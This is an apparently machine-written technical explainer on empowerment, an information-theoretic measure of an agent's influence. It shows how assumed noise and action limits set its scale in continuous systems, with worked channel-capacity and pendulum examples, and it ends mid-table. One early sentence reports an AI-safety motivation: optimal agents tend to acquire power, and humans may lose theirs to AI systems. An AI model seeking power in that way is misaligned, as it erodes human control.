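# How assumed noise and action limits set the scale of empowerment in continuous systems

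## Empowerment, and why it is infinite in a noiseless continuous world

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent can influence what it will later sense. It depends only on what the available actions could bring about from the present state, not on the agent's goals or what it goes on to do. An agent in the middle of an empty room has more empowerment than the same agent in a corner, because it can reach more places from the middle. An agent whose actions make no perceptible difference has zero empowerment.

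Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed the measure in 2005 as a general motivation for animals and robots: when they have no particular goal, they should move to where they have the most options. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2011), Jung, Polani and Stone showed that a simulated pendulum that always takes the action leading to the highest empowerment will swing itself up and balance there, though nobody has given it that task. More recently, the measure has attracted people who want to quantify power. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives two reasons from AI safety for doing so: optimal agents tend to acquire power under a wide range of objectives, and humans may gradually lose theirs as AI systems take over tasks.

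Comparing states by their empowerment requires finite scores. The definition gives finite scores on a grid of squares, but in a noiseless world with continuous positions and forces, it gives infinity almost everywhere. To get finite scores there, we have to assume a noise level and a limit on the actions.

### The channel from actions to sensors

Let A be the agent's action and S the sensor reading that follows it. The present state of the world, r, determines the probability p(s|a,r) of each reading s given each action a. In information theory, a table of probabilities like this is a channel. Like a telephone line, it has an input and a possibly garbled output. Here the input is the action and the output is the sensor reading.

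Three quantities lead to the definition, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a review of the field's first years, build them up in this order. The entropy of the reading,

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

is the uncertainty about S before anyone looks. Four equally likely readings have an entropy of 2 bits. The conditional entropy H(S|A) is the uncertainty about S that remains, on average, for someone who knows the action. The mutual information is the difference:

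I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A).

Suppose a coin flip decides the reading whatever the agent does. Then H(S) and H(S|A) are both 1 bit, so their difference, the mutual information, is zero.

Mutual information still depends on how often the agent picks each action. Empowerment removes that dependence by taking the best case over all possible action distributions:

E(r) = max over p(a) of I(A;S | r).

This maximum is the channel capacity. Jung and colleagues show why giving every action the same probability would be misleading, using an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one outcome and the last leads to another. Equal probabilities give a mutual information of about 0.08 bits, as if the agent had almost no influence. The maximising distribution gives the last action a probability of one half, which raises the mutual information to 1 bit, the right value for an agent with two real options.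 This distribution is used only to score the state, and an agent that seeks high empowerment does not act according to it.

Empowerment over a single action often fails to distinguish states, so researchers usually work with n-step empowerment, where A is a sequence of n actions and S is the reading after the last one. In the common "open-loop" version, the agent fixes the sequence in advance and observes nothing until the end. With N_A actions to choose from at each step, there are N_A to the power n sequences, so empowerment cannot exceed n log₂ N_A bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let each action depend on what has happened so far and count the whole trajectory as the outcome, but the same limit applies.

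### Counting outcomes on a grid

Now take a world that is both discrete and deterministic, where each action sequence leads to exactly one reading. Knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the reading, so H(S|A) is zero and empowerment is the largest value that H(S) can take. The entropy of a variable with k possible values is largest when all k are equally likely, and it is then log₂ k. The agent can always arrange this by picking one sequence for each outcome and using those sequences equally often. Therefore

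E(r) = log₂ (number of distinct readings the agent can reach from r).

*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) states the same result as a lemma. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) gives the simplest case, an agent on an infinite grid that can step up, down, left or right. It can reach four squares in one move, so its empowerment is 2 bits.

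Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's original demonstration was a maze in which the agent could also stand still. Five actions over five steps make 3,125 sequences, so the highest possible score is 11.6 bits, but no state comes near it. On open ground the sequences end on only 61 different squares, because most of them are roundabout ways of reaching the same places, and the score is 5.93 bits. In a corner where two walls meet, they end on only 21 squares and the score is 4.39 bits. These figures are a simple calculation from the counting rule. States differ in score because they differ in how many of their action sequences end on the same square.

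Nobody had to assume any noise to get these numbers. Two squares are either the same square or different ones, and the question of how far apart two outcomes must lie before they count as two does not arise. (One could say that the modeller answered it when drawing the grid.)

Discrete worlds can be noisy too. The noise is part of the transition probabilities, and it lowers empowerment by making the outcomes of different actions overlap. Jung and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions. In one state, both actions have the same result, and one-step empowerment is zero. In another, the two actions always have different results, and empowerment is 1 bit. In the third, the possible results overlap, and empowerment is about 0.77 bits, equivalent to 1.71 distinguishable actions, although the agent has two.

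### From squares to real numbers

Let the action be a real number, say the torque on a motor, and let the reading be a real number too, say an angle. The sum in the definition of entropy no longer works, since any exact value of a smoothly distributed quantity has probability zero. Its replacement is the differential entropy,

h(S) = −∫ p(s) log₂ p(s) ds,

where p(s) is now a probability density. It looks like the old formula with an integral sign in it, but it behaves differently. If S is uniform over an interval of width w, its density is 1/w and its differential entropy is log₂ w. For an interval of width 1 that is 0 bits. For width 1/2 it is −1 bit, and for width 1/1024 it is −10 bits. There is no such thing as negative ten bits of uncertainty, so the number cannot be a count of anything. It even depends on the units: an interval one metre wide has a differential entropy of 0 bits in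 metres and 6.64 bits in centimetres.

The difference h(S) − h(S|A) keeps its meaning because a change of units shifts both terms equally. As in the discrete case, this difference is the mutual information between action and reading, and its maximum over all action distributions is the capacity. The definition of empowerment therefore carries over to continuous systems unchanged, but without noise its value is infinite.

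Salge and colleagues show this with the plainest channel there is, one that copies the action to the sensor: s = a. Let a be uniform between 0 and 1. The reading is then uniform between 0 and 1 as well, so h(S) = log₂ 1 = 0. Next comes the conditional term. For someone who knows the action, the reading is a single point, an interval of width zero, and as w shrinks to zero log₂ w falls without limit. So h(S|A) = −∞, and

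I(A;S) = h(S) − h(S|A) = 0 − (−∞) = ∞.

Counting gives the same result without arithmetic on infinities. If the agent uses only the four actions 0, ¼, ½ and ¾, the sensor distinguishes them perfectly and the channel carries 2 bits. With 1,024 evenly spaced actions it carries 10 bits, and with a million nearly 20. The number of actions can grow without limit, so the capacity has no finite upper limit. The counting rule for discrete worlds still holds: empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes, which is infinite here.

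Empowerment is infinite even for an agent that has very little effect on the world. If we replace the copy channel with s = a/1000, the same action moves the outcome a thousandth as far. The reading is now uniform over an interval of width 1/1000, so h(S) is about −10 bits, but h(S|A) is still −∞ and the capacity is still infinite. A robot arm that can sweep across a room therefore has the same empowerment as one that can barely move.

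Without noise, empowerment in a continuous system can only separate states in which the agent has finitely many possible outcomes from states in which it has infinitely many. In a typical control problem, nearly every state of interest is of the second kind, so its empowerment is infinite. *C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026), a paper on safe navigation for robots, concludes that empowerment is infinite for any state in a deterministic continuous system. This is slightly too strong, because in the bicycle simulation of Jung and colleagues, a bicycle that has fallen over stays in the same state whatever the rider does, and its empowerment is zero with or without noise.

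### What a simulation gives instead of infinity

Although the empowerment of a noiseless pendulum is infinite, a program that tries to compute it will return a finite number, because it can test only finitely many actions. This is perhaps worse than returning infinity, because someone could mistake the number for a valid result.

Jung and colleagues' pendulum has five possible control values per step and a horizon of three steps, which makes 125 action sequences. On the grid, most sequences ended on the same squares as others, but here usually no two end in the same state. Slightly different pushes leave the pendulum at slightly different angles and speeds, and if the only test is whether two outcomes are equal, a difference in the ninth decimal place counts as much as half a turn. All 125 outcomes then count as distinct, so empowerment is log₂ 125, or 6.97 bits, whether the pendulum is hanging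 at rest or balanced upright. Their acrobot, a two-link gymnast on a high bar, has three actions and a horizon of five steps, so its empowerment is at most log₂ 243, or 7.92 bits. It would be lower far from the handstand, because there the third action, a balancing move, comes out the same as one of the other two.

These numbers reflect the programmer's list of actions. Increasing the pendulum's control values per step from five to ten adds exactly 3 bits to every state, although the pendulum itself has not changed. Salge and colleagues call this kind of score "meaningless" and attribute the problem to the lack of a natural noise level in a deterministic simulation. The finite precision of computer arithmetic does not solve it. Standard 64-bit numbers offer roughly 2 to the power 62 different values between 0 and 1, so the copy channel would have a capacity of about 62 bits, determined by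 the number format rather than by any agent.

Jung and colleagues address this problem by adding random noise to the simulated outcomes. They used Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.01 for the pendulum and the acrobot and 0.001 for the bicycle, and they suggest interpreting it as the limited resolution of the agent's actions or sensors. Outcomes that are close together relative to the noise then overlap and no longer count as separate. But if the noise is small compared with the typical gap between outcomes, they still don't overlap, and every state again scores close to the logarithm of the number of actions.

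### Why noise alone is not enough

If an agent can choose any real number as its action, noise alone does not make its empowerment finite. Empowerment is finite in Jung and colleagues' noisy simulations only because the agent chooses from a short, fixed list of actions.

Adding noise to the copy channel gives s = a + z, where z is uniform between 0 and 1. Actions 0.2 apart are now hard to distinguish, so the agent uses only 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each action produces readings in its own unit interval and can be identified from the sensor reading without error. The channel carries 10 bits with 1,024 such actions and nearly 20 with a million, and its capacity grows without limit if actions can be arbitrarily large. Gaussian noise has tails, so no spacing rules out errors completely, but with actions ten standard deviations apart, guessing the nearest one is wrong less than once in a million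 times. Salge and colleagues note that in their own method, without a constraint on the size of actions, the agent could space them widely enough to cancel out the noise.

Limiting the actions alone does not make the capacity finite either. In the first copy channel, a was limited to the interval from 0 to 1, and the capacity was still infinite. Trîmbiţaş (2012) covers the cases in the same order in the lecture notes *Gaussian Channel*. The capacity is infinite without noise, and also with noise if the input is unlimited. Trîmbiţaş writes that "the problem becomes interesting" when there is noise and the input is limited.

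With both limits, the score is finite and can be calculated exactly for this simple channel. Let a lie between 0 and 1 and let the noise be uniform with width w. The readings spread over an interval of width at most 1 + w, so h(S) is at most log₂(1 + w), while h(S|A) is log₂ w. The capacity is therefore at most log₂(1 + 1/w), and when 1/w is a whole number the agent reaches that value by using actions exactly w apart.

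| Noise width w | Actions the sensor can tell apart | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 3.46 bits |
| 0.01 | 101 | 6.66 bits |
| 0.001 | 1,001 | 9.97 bits |
| 0 | infinitely many | infinite |

The counting rule applies again, with w in place of the grid squares. The grid was part of the agent's world, but the copy channel doesn't determine w, because it is equally consistent with every row of this table.

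Most work on continuous empowerment uses Gaussian noise with variance N and, instead of restricting actions to a fixed interval, caps their mean square at P, which engineers call a power limit. In one dimension, the capacity is then ½ log₂(1 + P/N). When the outcome has several dimensions, the capacity is finite only if the noise affects every direction in which the agent can move the outcome. Salge and colleagues point out that if one direction is free of noise, the maximisation can put all the power into it, and the capacity is infinite again.

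### Who supplies the limits

The infinity is arguably an artefact, since no real sensor returns infinitely many digits, no real motor has unlimited strength, and Salge and colleagues say that relevant real-world systems always have noise. Some finite value is therefore right for a given machine, but computing it requires knowing how strong the motor is and how much noise there is, and the equations of an idealised pendulum don't specify the noise.

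In practice the modeller chooses the noise level and the action limit. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its definition of empowerment, as a noise term and a power budget on the actions. Shah, Polani and colleagues describe the noise as modelling a realistic sensor, and it also keeps the capacity finite. Their pendulums and flocks are simulated, so there is no physical sensor to measure. In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) add a small amount of noise to the final state, and the only reason they give is "to ensure finite channel capacity". Jung and colleagues say they knew no better way than trial and error to set the noise, time step and horizon for each problem.

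Salge and colleagues found that a different noise level or power limit can change the order of states ranked by empowerment. An agent that seeks out high empowerment needs only this order, so adding the same number of bits to every state would hardly affect it. When they raised the power limit on a simulated pendulum, a new ridge of high empowerment appeared around the position where it hangs straight down. The pendulum had swung itself up to balance at lower settings, but at the higher ones it stayed at the bottom.

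## How noise and action power combine into one scale

In a linear model with Gaussian noise, quadrupling the action power has the same effect on empowerment as cutting the noise variance to a quarter. The case with one action and one reading shows why, and the general case reduces to several copies of it.

### One action and one reading

Let the sensor reading be

s = g·a + z,

where g is the gain, the distance the outcome moves per unit of action, and z is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance N. The agent may use any distribution of actions whose mean square is at most P.

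For someone who knows the action, the noise is the only uncertainty left in the reading. So h(S|A) = h(Z), which for a Gaussian of variance N is ½ log₂(2πeN). The choice of actions does not affect this term, and the maximum therefore depends on how large h(S) can get. Action and noise are independent, so their variances add, and the variance of the reading is at most g²P + N. Of all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the largest entropy, as Trîmbiţaş notes in deriving the formula. Hence h(S) is at most ½ log₂(2πe(g²P + N)). Gaussian actions reach this value, because the sum of two Gaussians is again Gaussian. Subtracting one term from the other gives

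C = ½ log₂(1 + g²P/N).

With g = P = 1, the formula gives these scores:

| Noise variance N | Noise standard deviation | Empowerment C | 2 to the power C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 bits | 1.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 3.33 bits | 10.05 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 9.97 bits | 1,000 |

Once the signal is much stronger than the noise, each extra bit requires quadrupling P or cutting N to a quarter. Trîmbiţaş gives the same ratio in decibels for compact disc audio, where each additional bit corresponds to 6.02 decibels.

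Gaussian noise is usually assumed because many small independent disturbances add up to something close to a Gaussian. The assumption can also be considered cautious, because Shannon (1949) showed in *Communication in the Presence of Noise* that Gaussian noise gives the lowest capacity of any noise with the same power. If the real disturbance has variance N but some other shape, the true capacity is at least as high as the formula's.

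### How many options a score stands for

An agent with k perfectly distinguishable options has log₂ k bits of empowerment, so 2 to the power C can be read as a number of options. For this channel it equals √((g²P + N)/N), the standard deviation of the readings divided by that of the noise. Shannon reached the same ratio, multiplied by a constant near one, through a rough argument about how many signal amplitudes a receiver can tell apart "reasonably well". The constant depends on what that phrase means. The standard deviation of the noise, √N, therefore sets the effective resolution of the measure, and outcomes much closer together than √N hardly count as different.

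The count is only a rough guide to how many actions an observer can tell apart. At N = 0.01 it is ten. If the agent uses ten evenly spaced actions equally often, with a mean square of 1, their outcomes lie 0.35 apart, or about 3.5 standard deviations of the noise. An observer who always guesses the action whose outcome is nearest the reading is then wrong about 7% of the time. With five actions, the error rate drops to about 3 in 10,000. At N = 1 the count is 1.41, which is less than two options. An agent can still choose between +1 and −1, but an observer who goes by the sign of the reading will be wrong 16% of the time, and the sign carries only 0.37 bits.

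Capacity gives an exact count of distinguishable signals only over long sequences. Shannon pointed out that two signals that differ very little can still be told apart reliably if the difference lasts long enough. His geometric proof, if one sets g = 1 and uses the channel n times, treats the whole sequence of readings as one point in n-dimensional space. For large n, the noise almost certainly moves this point by a distance close to √(nN), and nearly all received points lie within √(n(P + N)) of the origin. The number of distinguishable sequences is at most the ratio of the volumes of balls with these two radii, which is ((P + N)/N)^(n/2), or a factor of 2^C for each use.

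An agent deciding where to stand has no such sequence. It acts once from its present state and is then usually in a different state with a different channel. A score of 3.33 bits therefore does not guarantee ten error-free choices.

### Several actions and several readings

An agent usually has more than one control value to choose and more than one reading to influence. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012), in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, treat this case with the model

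S = TA + Z.

A is now a list of all control values over the horizon, S is a list of the final readings, and Z is the noise added to each reading. (Noise that enters through the actuator behaves differently.) Each entry of the matrix T is how far one reading moves per unit of one control value.

Few real systems are linear, so T describes only small deviations from some reference course, normally the one the system follows if the agent does nothing. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) compute T by multiplying the derivatives of the dynamics at each step along that course. The power limit P applies to the whole list of control values, so with four steps and P = 1, the average mean square per step is a quarter. Tiomkin and colleagues note that P has units of energy rather than power, because it is a total over a fixed period.

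Each control value may affect several readings, and each reading may have its own noise, so the one-dimensional formula does not apply directly. Two changes of coordinates make it applicable.

The first is whitening, which makes the noise equal in all directions. If the noise in different readings is independent, whitening only requires dividing each reading by the standard deviation of its noise. If the noise is correlated, one first rotates the coordinates to line up with the independent directions of the noise, and then divides. Neither operation affects the mutual information, just as a change of units would not. T now includes the old noise levels, and the new noise has variance 1 in every direction.

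The second is the singular value decomposition, which writes the whitened matrix as a rotation, a set of stretches and another rotation. The matrix turns a sphere of equally strong actions into an ellipsoid of outcomes, whose half-axes are the gains. Salge and colleagues take the method from Telatar's work on radio links, *Capacity of Multi-antenna Gaussian Channels*. Telatar shows that the rotations don't change the capacity, because rotating the actions leaves their total power the same, and rotating noise that is equal in all directions leaves the noise the same. This leaves a set of separate one-dimensional channels, each with its own gain.

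The number of channels never exceeds the number of readings. Tiomkin and colleagues compute a pendulum's empowerment over half a second in one-millisecond steps, which gives 500 control values. But the state consists of only an angle and a speed, so there are two channels, each with its own gain.

### Dividing the power

The channels share one budget P. With noise variance N in each, channel i contributes ½ log₂(1 + gᵢ²Pᵢ/N), and the question is how to choose the Pᵢ. A little extra power in channel i raises its capacity in proportion to

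1 / (Pᵢ + N/gᵢ²).

If this rate were higher in one channel than in another, moving power from the second to the first would raise the total. All channels in use therefore have the same value of Pᵢ + N/gᵢ² at the optimum. A channel whose N/gᵢ² exceeds that value gets no power.

This is called water-filling, and it works like pouring an amount P of water into a vessel with a stepped floor, where the step for channel i has height N/gᵢ². The water covers the lowest step first, and its depth over each step is the power for that channel. Shannon found the same rule for dividing a transmitter's power among radio frequencies with unequal noise, and noted that at low power some frequencies go unused.

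The complete calculation for one state is as follows.

1. Work out T, the effect of small control values on the readings.
2. Whiten the noise, so that N = 1 in every direction.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of the whitened matrix to get the gains gᵢ.
4. Compute the floor heights 1/gᵢ², leaving out any gain of zero. Start by assuming that all these channels are in use. The water level is then (P + the sum of their floor heights) divided by their number. If the level is below the highest floor, drop that channel and compute the level again.
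5. Give each remaining channel a power equal to the water level minus its floor height, and add up ½ log₂(1 + gᵢ²Pᵢ).

For example, a device might have two levers and two sensors. Moving the first lever by one unit shifts the readings by 0.15 and 0.1, and moving the second shifts them by 0.05 and 0.3. The noise variances are 0.01 and 0.04. Dividing each sensor's shifts by its noise standard deviation, 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second, gives a matrix with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). Its gains are 2, for moving both levers the same way, and 1, for moving them in opposite directions. The floor heights are ¼ and 1.

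Let P be 2.75. With both channels in use, the water level is (2.75 + 0.25 + 1)/2 = 2, which is above both floors. The strong channel gets 1.75 of the power and the weak one gets 1. Their capacities are ½ log₂ 8 = 1.5 bits and ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits, so the empowerment is 2 bits. An even split of the power would give 1.97 bits, and putting all of it into the strong channel would give 1.79.

| Power limit P | Power in strong channel | Power in weak channel | Empowerment |
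|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 bits |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 bit |
| 2.75 | 1.75 | 1 | 2 bits |
| 6.75 | 3.75 | 3 | 3 bits |
| 14.75 | 7.75 | 7 | 4 bits |

The weaker gain has no effect on the score up to P = 0.75. Above that, its effect grows with P, so changing P can reverse the ranking of two states.

Some papers write the same calculation with a determinant. Chung and colleagues maximise ½ ln |FΣFᵀ + Σ_ε|, where F corresponds to T, Σ is the covariance of the actions and Σ_ε is that of the noise. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). To get a capacity, one also has to subtract the entropy of the noise, which this expression omits. If the noise is the same in every state, the omission shifts all scores equally and doesn't change their order.

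### A missing square

The capacity depends on the square of the gain, because an action with mean square P produces outcomes with mean square g²P. Several of the main papers on empowerment omit the square. Salge and colleagues write ½ log(1 + σᵢPᵢ) in their 2012 paper and 2013 review, and define σᵢ as a singular value of T. Tiomkin and colleagues do the same in 2023.

Telatar's formula uses the squares of the singular values. In his first example, every entry of the matrix is 1. With r receivers and t transmitters, the single non-zero singular value is √(rt), and the capacity is log(1 + rtP). (There is no factor of ½ because his signals are complex numbers.) The lecture notes by Loyka (2004), *MIMO Capacity*, state that the factor multiplying the power is λᵢ = σᵢ². Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, also correctly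 use eigenvalues of the controllability Gramian, a matrix from control theory, which correspond to squared gains. The units also show that the gain should be squared. If the action is a torque and the reading an angle, g²P/N is a pure number, whereas gP/N is not.

Leaving out the square makes strong and weak directions look more alike than they are. For a single channel with g = 10 and P = N = 1, the correct score is 3.33 bits, but the unsquared formula gives 1.73. With g = 0.1, the correct score is 0.007 bits, but the unsquared formula gives 0.069. In the example with the levers, leaving out the square lowers the score at P = 2.75 from 2 bits to 1.59 and brings the weak channel into use at P = 0.5 instead of 0.75.

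The arguments that these papers base on the formula still hold, though. The unsquared score is correct for a system whose gains are the square roots of the original ones, so power still goes to the strongest channel first and reaches the others later. But the printed formula can't be used to find the value of P at which a given change occurs. The error may be only in the notation, and the programs that produced the published landscapes may have used the squares.

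### Only the ratio matters

P and N appear in the capacity only as g²P/N. An agent with P = 1 and N = 0.01 has 3.33 bits of empowerment, and so does one with P = 100 and N = 1. With several channels, multiplying P and all the noise variances by a common factor also multiplies the water level and the floors by that factor, so the capacity stays the same. Whether a noise variance of 0.01 is small therefore depends on P and the gains.

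Only a common factor cancels, so the ratio of the noise in one reading to the noise in another remains a separate assumption. If the modeller in the lever example assumes a variance of 0.01 for both sensors, the gains change from 2 and 1 to 3.32 and 1.20, and the score at P = 2.75 rises from 2 bits to 2.82. Changing P could not reproduce this change in the two gains.

In their 2012 paper, Salge and colleagues set every noise variance to 1 "without loss of generality". This is algebraically correct. Someone who knows that an angle sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 radians can multiply the angle row of T by 100 and use unit noise. P is then in units of the noise, and T still contains the assumption about the noise.

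For the pendulum, however, Salge and colleagues take T straight from the equations of motion, in radians and radians per second, and use unit noise for both readings. Taken literally, this means the angle sensor has a standard deviation of 1 radian, or 57 degrees. One of their landscapes runs from 0.20 to 0.33 bits, so the agent has at most about 1.26 distinguishable options in any state. The controller still swings the pendulum up because it only compares states with each other. The model can also describe a finer sensor and a weaker agent, since the landscape for P = 0.1 with unit noise is the same as the one for P = 0.00001 with standard deviations of 0.01. But it still assumes that the noise in the angle, in radians, equals the noise in the speed, in radians per second, although the physics of the pendulum doesn't require the two to be equal.

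Fixing N at 1 also makes the score depend on the units of the state, although mutual information itself does not. If the same pendulum's state is in degrees and degrees per second, and the noise variance is still 1, both gains are 57.3 times as large, which is equivalent to raising P by a factor of about 3,283.

Tiomkin and colleagues also use standard Gaussian observation noise for their pendulum, but they add that this noise "effectively determines the resolution" at which they consider the final state.

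Raising P is exactly equivalent to lowering N by the same factor only in the linear model. A real pendulum responds differently to one push that carries it over the top than to a hundred small ones, and a matrix that describes responses to small pushes cannot represent this difference. Tiomkin and colleagues therefore assume that P is small. A modeller can still get a high ratio of P to N within the linear range by making N even smaller.

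P may also limit the actions an agent actually takes. In the pendulum controller of Salge and colleagues, it limits both the pushes the motor gives and the hypothetical pushes used to calculate empowerment. Dividing both P and N by four would leave the empowerment of every state unchanged, but it would halve the maximum force the motor could apply.

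## Why a change of scale reorders states

Raising the ratio of P to N raises the empowerment of every state in which the agent has any influence, but faster in some states than in others. One state can therefore have higher empowerment than another at one ratio and lower empowerment at a different ratio. Salge and colleagues call this an inversion of the empowerment landscape, and it can happen in very simple systems.

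Suppose an agent can board one of two vehicles. In state X, the agent rides a trolley that moves 2 metres along a rail per unit of action and cannot move sideways, so the gains are 2 and 0. In state Y, it rides a cart on an open floor that moves 1 metre per unit of action in either of two perpendicular directions, so the gains are 1 and 1. The power limit P and the noise variance N are the same for both vehicles.

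On the trolley, all the power goes into one direction, and the score is ½ log₂(1 + 4P/N). On the cart, water-filling splits the power evenly between two equal directions, and the score is log₂(1 + P/(2N)).

| P/N | X: trolley (2, 0) | Y: cart (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.028 bits | 0.007 bits |
| 1 | 1.16 bits | 0.58 bits |
| 12 | 2.81 bits | 2.81 bits |
| 100 | 4.32 bits | 5.67 bits |
| 10,000 | 7.64 bits | 12.29 bits |

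The scores are equal when 1 + 4P/N is the square of 1 + P/2N, which happens at P/N = 12. Both vehicles then offer the equivalent of seven distinguishable options. An agent that seeks empowerment boards the trolley when P/N is below 12 and the cart when it is above. If P is 1, the switch comes at a noise standard deviation of 29 centimetres, so changing the assumed position error from 30 centimetres to 28 changes the agent's choice from the trolley to the cart.

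### The largest gain and the product of the gains

When the ratio P/N is low, the agent's actions have a barely detectable effect in any direction, and it does best to put all its power into the strongest one. The score is then roughly 0.72 g₁²P/N bits, where g₁ is the largest gain, and the other gains hardly affect it. At P/N = 0.01, the cart would score practically the same if it could move in only one direction.

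When the ratio is high, the water in the water-filling procedure is deep and every usable direction gets nearly the same share of the power. With k usable directions, the score is approximately

C ≈ (k/2) log₂(P/N) + log₂(g₁g₂…g_k) − (k/2) log₂ k.

Each quadrupling of P/N now adds k bits, so it adds 1 bit for the trolley and 2 for the cart. The state with more usable directions must eventually win, however small its gains are. If two states have the same number of usable directions, the first and last terms cancel and the product of the gains decides. (The gap between the two states then no longer depends on P/N, which matters for what happens as the noise shrinks to zero.)

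*MIMO I*, a chapter in Tse and Viswanath's textbook on wireless communication, derives both regimes for radio links with several antennas at each end. At a low ratio, capacity depends on how much energy arrives through the best path. At a high ratio, the link benefits from carrying several streams at once, and among links with the same sum of squared gains, the one with equal gains has the highest capacity. The cart has a higher capacity than the trolley at high ratios, even though the sum of its squared gains is only half as large.

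In the high-ratio regime, empowerment can differ from power in the ordinary sense, because a direction counts if the agent can move the outcome along it by more than the noise, whether or not anyone cares about that direction. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent can raise its empowerment by disturbing meaningless variables that it controls, so they restrict which variables count. In a simulation of an ant-like robot with a ball, for instance, one version scores all 42 variables and another scores only the ball's position. This restriction removes rows from the matrix, which can change the order of states just as a change of noise can.

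With two directions, the gains g₁ and g₂ determine whether two states change order as P/N grows. While only the stronger direction is in use, the equivalent number of options, 2 to the power C, is √(1 + g₁²P/N), a curve that flattens as it rises. Once the second direction comes into use, the curve continues as a straight line with slope g₁g₂/2. The state with the larger g₁ therefore has higher empowerment at low P/N, and the state with the larger product g₁g₂ has higher empowerment at high P/N. If these are different states, the order reverses exactly once. If one state has both the larger g₁ and the larger product, it leads at every ratio, because its curve is already higher when the other state's curve becomes straight and is at least as steep from then on.

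With three or more directions, the order can change more than once. If state X has gains of 2, 0.03 and 0.03, and state Y has gains of 1, 1 and 0.0003, X has higher empowerment up to a ratio of 12, Y has higher empowerment from there to about 2 million, and X has higher empowerment again above that.

### A pendulum that stayed at the bottom

The pendulum is the standard test for empowerment in continuous systems, and researchers generally assume that the upright position should have the highest empowerment. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) gives the usual reason, that gravity helps an upright pendulum reach other states. It then judges three methods partly by whether they bring the pendulum to rest upright, and only one does so consistently. In 2017, Tiomkin and colleagues made the more careful claim that a pendulum with a weak motor and a low-energy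 control signal can reach more distinguishable futures from the top than from the bottom. The low-energy condition matters if the ranking of states depends on P.

In 2012, Salge and colleagues varied P to see what would happen. Their model follows the pendulum in a few long steps of length Δt. During each step, the angle changes by the current speed times Δt. The speed changes by Δt times the sum of two accelerations, one from gravity at the current angle and one from the agent's push. Suppose the agent makes three pushes. Per unit of push, the final angle changes by

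2Δt², Δt² and 0

for the first, second and third push, and the final speed changes by

Δt(1 + c·cos Φ), Δt and Δt.

Here c stands for Δt²g/l, where g is gravitational acceleration and l is the pendulum's length. Φ is the angle from the top that the pendulum would have after two steps without pushes. These two rows form the matrix T.

Only one of the six entries depends on the state. The first push shifts the angle, which changes the pull of gravity and therefore the final speed. Gravity amplifies the push near the top and opposes it near the bottom. With fewer than three steps this effect does not occur, so every state has the same empowerment. Salge and colleagues used the corresponding four-step matrix for their landscapes and controller. It has two rows and four columns, and therefore also two gains.

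The controller is greedy and runs a hundred times a second in a much finer simulation of the pendulum. Each time, it computes where several pushes would take the pendulum if each lasted half a second, then applies the one that leads to the state with the highest empowerment. The pushes are evenly spaced between full force in one direction and full force in the other, where full force is the square root of one step's share of P.

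Salge and colleagues started the pendulum at the bottom and varied both P and Δt from 0.1 to 1.5. In some runs the pendulum swung up and came to rest at the top, in others it kept oscillating or going round, and in others it stayed at the bottom.

The empowerment landscapes that Salge and colleagues plotted for P = 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 show why the last case occurs. With Δt at 0.7 seconds and low power, the hanging position lies in a region of low empowerment, so the controller leaves it. As P rises, a new ridge appears around the hanging position, and the controller stays there. They attribute this change to water-filling, which also allocates power to the channel with the smaller gain when P is higher.

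The ridge is a local maximum, however, and a greedy controller that starts on a local maximum stays there even if a higher one exists elsewhere. In their 2013 review, Salge and colleagues describe the upright position as highly empowered in all the landscapes. The pendulum's staying at the bottom therefore shows only that the hanging position had become more empowered than its neighbours, and the upright position may still have been more empowered than either.

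P also sets the force of the motor, so two runs with different P involve different machines. Δt affects only the landscape, not the simulated pendulum or its motor. For every value of P, Salge and colleagues found at least one value of Δt that brought the pendulum to the top. When another Δt at the same P left it at the bottom or going round in circles, the landscape must have been the cause, because the machine and the greedy rule were the same.

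The comparison across P is harder to interpret because P changes the motor as well as the measure. A stronger motor can still push as gently as a weaker one, so a lack of force cannot explain why the pendulum stayed down at high P. The ridge is a good explanation. But P also affects how fast the pendulum reaches the top, and Salge and colleagues say that this influences whether it stops there or overshoots. The boundary between resting and circling therefore reflects both the motor and the measure. They could have separated the two by fixing the motor's maximum force and changing only the noise, but they kept the noise variance at 1 throughout.

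Very short and very long values of Δt also cause problems. When Δt is very short, the landscape rises smoothly towards the top but loses the ridges that guide the pendulum there. The controller may then push the pendulum up to the angle where gravity balances the motor and hold it there. When Δt is very long, the linear approximation breaks down and the landscape fills with fine stripes. Later work has not found a general rule for choosing the horizon. Tiomkin and colleagues computed the capacity of three linear systems and found that it always rises with power but peaks at a particular time. In 2026, Chung and colleagues reported that their controller was still highly sensitive to the planning horizon and that a longer horizon did not always work better.

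### The reversal in numbers

The three-step matrix is small enough to work through by hand. Salge and colleagues do not give a value for g/l, so this example uses 9.81 per second squared, the value for a pendulum one metre long, and Δt = 0.7 seconds. Then c is 4.81. The factor 1 + c·cos Φ is 5.81 for a pendulum at rest at the top, where cos Φ is 1, and −3.81 for one at rest at the bottom, where cos Φ is −1. The squared gains are as follows.

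| Position | Larger squared gain | Smaller squared gain | Their product |
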